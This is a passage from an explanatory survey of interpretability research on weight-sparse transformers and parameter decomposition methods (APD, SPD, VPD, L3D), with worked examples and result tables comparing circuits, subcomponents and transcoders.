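A bilinear layer still has as many weights as an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reduce the number of connections. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If a neuron's four weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the limit is two, they keep 0.9 and −1.2. They started training with all weights available and gradually lowered the limit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

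Sparsity is meant to discourage a network from spreading a concept over many neurons. An ordinary network can do this freely, but a sparse one would waste its few connections. Gao and colleagues did include one dense component, a table of how often each token follows another, so that the sparse weights would not have to store these frequencies.

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so the researchers isolated the part responsible for each of 20 simple tasks. Each task offers two possible completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program learns which nodes to keep, aiming for the smallest set that reaches a loss of 0.15 (a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer). A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. The program freezes all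 other nodes at their average activations over the training data.

The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark and predicts the matching one.

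The circuit's neurons and attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues hope that people could eventually find circuits like this without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about two other circuits they worked out by hand, which had many more outside connections. All three circuits came from tasks that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

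Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems. Gao and colleagues think that weight-sparse models are unlikely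 ever to match the most capable models.

### Are the small circuits faithful?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not match what the full model was doing.

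The most striking result came from a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently build a new mechanism out of the model's parts instead of finding one that was already there.

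Individual circuits had similar problems. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word back to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. This still worked because the nodes kept in the circuit were active almost only on names. Another node seemed to detect questions in the pruned circuit but did not in the full model.

Drori also tested the circuits on new inputs. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", to match the first name. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still got 81% of prompts right, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed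 almost completely on these same-gender prompts.

A likely explanation, offered by a commenter, is that in a big enough network, a program can choose which nodes to remove so that the resulting errors cancel out. The commenter suggested removing random or deliberately unfavourable sets of nodes instead, as recent parameter decomposition methods do. Drori found another loophole in the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the activations and can amplify a weak signal from a few nodes. Blocking this loophole made the circuits much larger but did not reliably make them generalise better.

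As Drori says, these results count against the pruning more than against sparse training. They also do not fully apply to the original circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages would have produced a circuit of about 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task, which might be more faithful but would be much less readable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which irrelevant nodes take values from other, randomly chosen inputs.

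Their best evidence of faithfulness is a prediction that held in the unpruned model. Another of their circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in fifty give only 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten. The model should therefore close long nested lists with only one bracket, as if they were flat, and the unpruned model did so.

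### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by examining when a single weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to describe those places.

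To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it in the described places leaves the loss 0.0001 above its original value, restoring it there recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 above its original value, that recovers 20%. A description passes if the described places recover at least 75%, the other places recover at most 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition rules out descriptions that succeed by covering nearly everything.

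| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero MLP weights. According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but the strictest test gives 10 to 15%. The gap between sparse and dense models is more reliable, because it remained regardless of which language model wrote the descriptions, even though the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points.

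One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model seems to detect numbers, and its nine input weights have separate roles, with different weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activations could easily miss this division.

The method still leaves at least 85% of the nonzero weights without a reliable description. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the functions cannot express, because the functions can check only nearby tokens, not meaning. For one weight in the quotation circuit, descriptions based only on the current token failed badly, but descriptions that could also use up to eight earlier tokens passed. Even a successful description shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

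### What readable models reveal about ordinary ones

The bracket circuit gives some reason to think that sparse and dense models solve tasks in similar ways, because dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists. However, nobody had traced a circuit in those dense models. Gao and colleagues also linked the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

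Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found less similarity. They trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple formal proofs. The two versions' circuits for the same task shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. A circuit diagram from a sparse model is therefore not a reliable guide to a dense one. The two versions may still work the same way, though, since Drori got conflicting circuits from a single model just by rerunning the pruning.

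It may be more practical to modify existing models. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained models with up to 7 billion weights, cutting their attention connections to about 0.4% of the original number without raising the loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. But the weight matrices remain dense, so sparse attention does not by itself make individual weights easier to read.

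Readable models can also be used to test other interpretability tools. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only 8 can be active at once. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss. When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The dense layer had to compress an existing set of neurons, which ordinary training does not require, so this result does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function.

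Because Korznikov and colleagues knew the model's real neurons, they could check whether an SAE or a transcoder would recover them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's output directions averaged 0.71 and the SAE's averaged 0.47. Imitating the layer's computation clearly helped, but the transcoder still missed a good deal, even with exactly the right number of features and level of sparsity.

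## How does parameter decomposition work?

Parameter decomposition leaves a trained network unchanged and rewrites its weights as a sum of simpler parts, called components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose three requirements for these components. They should add up to the original weights (faithfulness). The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input (minimality). Each should involve few layers and few directions within a layer (simplicity).

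Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity each rule out decompositions that the other two would allow. If the whole network is a single component, the decomposition is faithful and minimal but not simple. If each weight is its own component, the components are simple and add up to the network, but the decomposition isn't minimal because most inputs need a great many weights. Without faithfulness, the components could add up to a different network that produces the same outputs.

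Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms at a time. For example, if a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing the weights that store it should change what the model writes about the sky and little else. These weights may be spread over many neurons and layers, so a component need not be a single neuron or attention head.

### Splitting a small matrix

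Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 2x₁ + 1x₂

y₂ = 1x₁ + 3x₂

We can split its weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes to another. A piece uvᵀ computes v·x and adds that multiple of u to the output. One way to split this matrix is by input:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, with v₁ = (1, 0), u₁ = (2, 1), v₂ = (0, 1), u₂ = (1, 3)

On the input (1, 0), the first piece reads 1 and writes (2, 1). The second reads 0 and writes nothing, so we can remove all or part of it without changing the output.

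We could also split the matrix by output, with one piece for y₁ and another for y₂. These pieces also add up to W, but we need both of them for the input (1, 0).

| Input | Pieces needed, split by input | Pieces needed, split by output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

If the data usually contain only one active input at a time, splitting by input is more minimal. But if later layers ignored y₂, splitting by output would be better, because we could always remove the piece for y₂. The best split depends on both the data and the rest of the network, so parameter decomposition has to run the network.

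Unlike singular value decomposition, parameter decomposition can also split a matrix into more pieces than its rank. It can therefore split a rank-two matrix that writes three features to a plane into three pieces, one for each feature.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), came from Apollo Research in January 2025. Each component is a complete set of weights for the whole network, so a single component can include a mechanism that spans several layers. APD trains the components by repeating these steps:

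1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Add up only the k components with the largest estimates, and run the network again with the resulting weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring the second output closer to the first, to bring the sum of all components closer to the original weights, and to lower the rank of the components used.

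In practice, APD picks the top components across a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more than others.

This first version worked only on toy networks, partly because it needed too much memory. A thousand components take up a thousand times as much memory as the network itself. Researchers also had to choose k without knowing in advance how many mechanisms a real network uses on an input. If k is too large, for example, APD spreads one computation over several components.

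The third problem was that gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a component. Suppose an attention head puts 99.9% of its attention on one position. A tiny change to the head's weights hardly alters that attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the weights could shift the attention elsewhere.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

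Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), published in June 2025. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

Wˡ ≈ Σ_c u_cˡ (v_cˡ)ᵀ

Here l labels the matrix and c the subcomponent. A subcomponent takes much less memory than a full matrix. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, it consists of 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The disadvantage is that a mechanism that spans several layers, or has a higher rank, now consists of several subcomponents that someone has to group together afterwards.

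SPD replaces both the gradients and the choice of k with causal importance, a value g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, we should be able to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and if g is 1, we have to keep all of it. In the small matrix above, split by input, the first piece has a causal importance of 1 on the input (1, 0) and the second has 0.

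Measuring these values directly would take far too many runs of the network, so SPD trains a small extra network for each subcomponent to predict its value. To test the predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m and runs the network with the masked weights W′:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

The random number r_c ranges from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, and one with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. If g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

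Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high predicted causal importance. Each subcomponent's predicted importance therefore falls until removing any more of that subcomponent would noticeably change the output. The number of subcomponents in use can vary from input to input, so researchers don't have to choose a fixed number in advance.

### Why SPD removes random amounts

A simpler test, removing every unimportant subcomponent completely and checking that the output stays the same, can miss subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose we add two more subcomponents to the small matrix's decomposition. A adds 4x₁ to y₁, and B subtracts 4x₁ from y₁. They add up to zero, so the decomposition is still faithful.

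On the input (1, 0), y₁ should be 2. If A and B both have a causal importance of 0, the masked layer gives y₁ = 2 + 4(m_A − m_B).

| Mask on A | Mask on B | y₁ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 7.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 16 |

Removing both pieces, or keeping both, produces no error, but independent random masks produce an average squared error of 16/6, or about 2.67. Training can eliminate this error by raising both causal importances to 1, which incurs a penalty whenever x₁ is active. It can also shrink A and B to zero without increasing the loss, because they were never part of the real computation.

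A less obvious kind of cancellation would let a decomposition replace the network's mechanisms with invented ones. Suppose a layer copies points in a plane, and the points always lie in one of five evenly spaced directions. The layer is a two-by-two identity matrix, which splits into two pieces, and most inputs need both. A false decomposition could instead have five pieces, one to copy the points in each direction, so that each input needs only one piece.

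The five pieces add up to 2.5 times the original matrix, so the false decomposition would also need a filler of −1.5 times the matrix to be faithful. If we always removed every unimportant piece, the false decomposition would reproduce every output with fewer active pieces than the true one. Random masks reveal the problem because they sometimes keep the filler and remove most of the other unneeded pieces. If only the filler and the right piece are left, the output is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 times what it should be.

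In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe an extreme case, with a separate component for every item in the training data and one filler component. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table of the network's answers and would not explain how the network computed them. The researchers also want to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the network should give the right output on both inputs when it uses the two sets together. This works only if components don't disrupt the output on inputs that don't need them.

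### Adversarial Parameter Decomposition

Testing with random masks measures the average error, which can be small even when the worst error is large. For example, a decomposition could contain 100 pairs of pieces, where one piece in each pair adds 0.1 to an output and the other subtracts 0.1 from the same output. With independent random masks, the errors mostly cancel and the average squared error is 0.17. But if the masks keep all the positive pieces and remove all the negative ones, the output is wrong by 10, a squared error of 100. Random sampling would almost never find this combination.

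Bushnaq and colleagues saw this happen in practice when they trained decompositions of language models with random masks alone. They could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains with masks in which an optimiser adjusts the numbers r_c to change the output as much as possible. The rest of the training adjusts the subcomponents and their causal importances to keep the output from changing.

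However, an optimiser with complete freedom would be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, many inactive circuits add a little noise to the output, and the noise mostly cancels. We don't want to count these circuits as important, but the optimiser could keep the ones with positive noise and remove the ones with negative noise, as with the 100 pairs, so that the noise no longer cancels.

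To prevent this, VPD evaluates a decomposition by applying the same adversarial values of r to a whole batch of texts, so that only flaws affecting many texts cause a large error. During training, it uses an approximation that takes less compute, in which the optimiser keeps the values of r from one batch to the next and adjusts them only three times per step. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition needs to be. They suggest asking which ablations people are likely to perform in practice. That criterion is reasonable for editing a model, but it means that what counts as one of the network's mechanisms depends partly on how hard somebody searches for damaging masks.

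VPD also penalises subcomponents that matter too often. A rank-one piece can still contain two unrelated mechanisms if, for example, both write to the same direction:

uv_Aᵀ + uv_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ

The right-hand side is a single rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when the value it read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. SPD's training objective doesn't favor separating the two jobs, because the penalty for one subcomponent needed at 100 positions in the text is the same as the total penalty for two that are each needed at 50.

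The new penalty multiplies the number of positions where a subcomponent is needed by a logarithm that grows with that number. One subcomponent needed at 100 positions has a penalty of 100 × log₂(101), or about 666, while two needed at 50 positions each have a total penalty of 2 × 50 × log₂(51), or about 567, so training now favours two separate subcomponents. It should not split a single mechanism, because both halves would usually be needed at all 100 positions, which would double the penalty.

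The complete quantity that VPD minimises has five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

| Term | Formula | What it penalises | Coefficient β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)), with r chosen to maximise it | Changes in output under damaging masks | 0.5 |
| Random | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)), with r random | Changes in output under typical masks | 0.5 |
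| Importance | Σ_c g_cᵖ | Using many subcomponents at once | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Σ_c g_cᵖ log₂(1 + n_c) | Subcomponents that are needed often | 0.0001 |
| Δ | Mean square of the entries of Δ | Weights left out of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

In these formulas, f(x; W) is the network's output on input x with weights W, and D measures the difference between two outputs. The importance and frequency terms are averages over all positions in a batch, and n_c is the sum of g_cᵖ over those positions. The coefficients are a poor guide to how much each term matters, because the terms have very different sizes.

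Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents:

Δˡ = Wˡ − Σ_c u_cˡ (v_cˡ)ᵀ

VPD treats Δ as an extra component, so the components always sum exactly to the original weights. It sets Δ's causal importance to 0, so the masks can remove any amount of it. If Δ contained anything the network needed, removing it would change the output.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A causal importance of 0.1 incurs a penalty of only 0.01 at p = 2, but about 0.4 at p = 0.4. The pressure on causal importances to be exactly zero is therefore weak at first and increases during training.

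Decomposing language models also required a better way to predict causal importance. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, added an attention layer so that the predictor could take the other words in the text into account. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" is probably more important for what follows, but a predictor that looks at each word separately could give both the same value.

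VPD uses a single transformer that takes all the activations as input and predicts every causal importance. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The masks should prevent this transformer from performing the language model's computation itself, but anyone who wants to know which subcomponents matter on a new text has to rely on its predictions.

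### Tests on networks with known answers

Researchers first tested these methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, stores five features in two dimensions and then recovers them. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so a correct decomposition should have one piece for each column.

The table shows the average cosine similarity between each column and its closest piece (1 means they point in the same direction) and the average ratio of their lengths. The last two networks have an extra layer that copies the compressed features unchanged.

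| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with copying layer | Not recovered | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with copying layer | Not recovered | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions in the first two networks, but its pieces were about 7 to 11% too short. SPD mostly corrected the lengths. It could use up to 20 subcomponents for the smallest network, but 15 of them shrank to almost nothing.

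The copying layer is the more interesting test because it resembles the example with the five directions. A transcoder could reduce its loss by dividing this layer into more and more features. SPD split it into two subcomponents in the small network and ten in the large one, in each case the fewest that can add up to the layer's weights. This supports the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, though only in a very simple case.

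Christensen and Smith tested SPD on a two-layer transformer that forms an induction head. In each sequence, a special token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the transformer has to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. SPD found the expected two steps. It used one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix, but 11 for the second layer's value matrix. Christensen and Smith think this last matrix needs more because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy.

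The decomposed transformer gave almost the same answers as the original, but its attention patterns in the first layer were noticeably different. This may be harmless, since most positions in that layer have no effect on the answer. Still, it shows that a decomposed model can match the original's outputs without matching its computation at every step.

In a third group of toy networks, each network computes more functions than it has neurons, which Braun and colleagues called compressed computation in the APD paper. The basic version has 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time, and has to compute x + ReLU(x) for each one with 50 neurons. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons and supplies the x term, so the neurons only have to supply the 100 ReLU functions.

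Braun and colleagues found an APD component for each of the 100 inputs, although some components also contained part of the computation for a second input. SPD produced cleaner results, splitting the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per input. Each subcomponent connected to the same neurons the network used for that input.

The two methods gave different results for the neurons' output weights. APD split them into 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which suggests that a single mechanism carries the whole layer's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD is right and APD went wrong because k was badly chosen. But they did not know the answer beforehand, so this part of the experiment applied SPD more than it tested it.

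Both methods also worked when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, though APD made more errors than with a single layer. SPD also succeeded on a three-layer version, on which APD worked less well.

Knowing the correct decomposition also makes it easier to choose the training settings. In the compressed computation network, SPD assigned several subcomponents to each input when the penalty on causal importance was too low, and split the output weights into too many parts when it was too high. In a real network, nobody knows how many subcomponents there should be, so researchers have to judge the settings by how well the masked network reproduces the original and how few subcomponents it uses.

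### Does the compressed computation network use superposition?

The compressed computation network was appealing partly because it seemed to compute in superposition, with each neuron helping to compute several functions. A network without superposition could use its 50 neurons to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored function would have an average squared error of about 0.167, so the average over all 100 would be about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this when its inputs were sparse.

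Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that this advantage came from an unintended feature of the design. The network represents its inputs as 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions are not quite at right angles to each other, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others through the residual connection. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this leakage, without computing any more ReLU functions.

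They showed that training the original network is equivalent to training a single layer to produce

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that describes the leakage. With M set to zero, the layer no longer beat the 0.083 baseline on sparse inputs. Its advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point. And when they took a layer that had learned with leakage and trained it further without any, its loss immediately returned to the baseline. They also built weights by hand from M alone, which beat the baseline but not the trained network, so some of what the network does remains unexplained.

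This is strong evidence against superposition, so the experiment provides much weaker evidence that APD and SPD can separate computations in superposition. It does not mean that they decomposed the network wrongly, because the input pieces still matched the neurons that the network used for each input.

A better test may now be available. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Using the fourth power encourages the network to spread its error across its functions. Suppose it can either make an error of 1 on half of its functions and none on the rest, or an error of 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first option and 0.56 for the second, so ordinary training favors the first.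 The average fourth power is 0.5 and 0.32, so the new training favors the second.

The resulting network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. A description that lists the combinations and adds only three numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss, while the solution that ignores half the functions had about 28 times the loss.

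Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use this network to test APD and SPD. They have not fully explained why its individual weights vary as they do, but they understand how it works much better than anyone understood the original.

### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) is a related method that looks for structure in gradients. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced it in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, published between APD and SPD. L3D measures how much the network's output on each input differs from its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then calculates the gradient of this difference with respect to the weights, which shows how slightly changing each weight would increase or decrease the difference.

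In the small matrix from earlier, the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 1), and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3). Suppose we take the squared distance between these outputs and compute its gradient for one input at a time, holding the other output fixed. For the input (1, 0), the gradient is (2, −4) for the two weights on x₁ and zero for the two weights on x₂. For the input (0, 1), only the weights on x₂ have a nonzero gradient. We can therefore use the gradients to see which weights matter together, although (2, −4) is not the same direction as the weights themselves, (2, 1).

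L3D collects many such gradients and learns a dictionary of directions, called subnetworks, that can reconstruct each gradient from a few entries:

G ≈ V_out · top-k(V_in · G)

Here G is the gradient. V_in measures how much of each subnetwork the gradient contains, the top-k step keeps only the largest of these values, and V_out turns them back into a gradient. This is much like a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients. The subnetworks do not have to add up to the original weights, so L3D can find weights that work together without accounting for the whole network.

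Chrisman and colleagues used L3D to recover the expected subnetworks in several toy networks. In a network that represented five features in two dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. In a network whose outputs were fixed mixtures of ten inputs, the error was 6.4%, and the subnetworks closely matched the mixing coefficients. In a deeper network that squared each of its five inputs, L3D found one subnetwork for each input, but the error was 32%, probably in part because the chosen k allowed an average of only half a subnetwork per input.

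L3D, like APD, relies on gradients, so it could miss weights that matter only when they change a lot. Chrisman and colleagues checked this by changing the weights along one subnetwork at a time. In the network that squares its inputs, even fairly large changes mainly affected the output for the matching input, and other outputs began to change only when the weight changes were larger still. They also applied L3D to one attention layer of a small language model and found many subnetworks that looked interpretable, but the reconstruction error was 40%.

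## What has parameter decomposition found in language models?

The most thorough application of parameter decomposition to a language model so far is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which Bushnaq and colleagues used Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) on a complete model. The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million weights, and they trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, but not its embedding and unembedding matrices.

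The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 had an average causal importance noticeably above zero. At a typical position in a text, 205 of these (about 2%) matter. The last layer accounts for 92 of the 205 and the second layer for only 19.

A subcomponent has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so 205 of them contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% as many as the original matrices. Someone explaining one prediction therefore has less to study. But all 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full decomposition is not much smaller than the model and doesn't reduce how much there is to learn about it.

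The decomposition also took a lot of computation. By a rough count, training the network that predicts causal importance took twice as much as training the language model, not counting the repeated runs with masked weights.

### How well do the subcomponents reproduce the model?

If the decomposition is right, the model should make nearly the same predictions using only the subcomponents that matter on each input. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss on new text under several kinds of mask, leaving out Δ, the small remainder that the subcomponents do not cover.

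| Subcomponents used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

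"Pretraining compute recovered" is how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss as the reduced model. A figure of 11.8% means that the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. The percentage falls quickly as loss rises, because loss improves very slowly late in training. An increase of just 0.01 lowers the compute recovered by almost a fifth. A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means that the model gives the correct next token about 20% less probability on average.

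Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparable figure, 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4 when a 16-million-latent SAE replaces a single layer's activations. I would not conclude much from the comparison because the two models differ so much in size and training, although VPD's result seems much better in that its figures cover every layer at once.

The results are more worrying with adversarial masks, where an optimiser searches for how much of each supposedly unimportant subcomponent to remove to do the most damage. The table shows how far the resulting predictions diverge from the original model's (0 means identical).

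| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, and so used no information about language, would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that, even though the optimiser is not allowed to alter any subcomponent with a causal importance of 1.

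Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness should be possible, though they do not aim for complete robustness. Without that improvement, explanations of single inputs may not combine into an explanation of the whole model.

### How does VPD compare with transcoders?

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLP layers at once, and measured how much the loss rose. Counting active units fairly is hard because one feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, while VPD needs subcomponents from two matrices for each MLP layer. They therefore counted active units per module, per reconstructed MLP layer, and by the total number of weights in those units. On all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at a given sparsity.

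However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final predictions, while they had trained the transcoders only to match each MLP layer's output. When they also trained the transcoders on the final predictions, VPD no longer had an advantage in sparsity. With 16 active features per layer, for example, one set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

These transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained under. Each one can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders.

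| | Rise in loss on original activations | Rise in loss with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that accurately imitated its MLP layer would do about equally well in both columns. These transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the predictions but makes them a worse guide to what each layer computes. Training each transcoder separately reduced the problem, but the loss still rose by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

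Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare how coherent the units are. They showed a language model several passages that activate a unit and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. These results depended on ignoring causal importances below 0.1, which greatly improved VPD's scores. The cut-off is reasonable because it hardly changes the loss (2.95 instead of 2.94), but the dependence on it makes VPD look more like it matches transcoders than outperforms them.

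The transcoders that were sparser than VPD were less coherent, and those that matched its coherence used more active features. VPD's advantage is that a single decomposition is both fairly sparse and fairly coherent.

Parameter decomposition's clearest advantage over transcoders is on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as much room for subcomponents. By a stricter count than before, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 every time, with similar sparsity and loss. When they enlarged the transcoders from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion.

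A second test for splitting compared output directions. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the large one, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one in the largest. This test is weaker than it looks, because VPD's directions do not match well between runs, and a subcomponent with no close match cannot have two.

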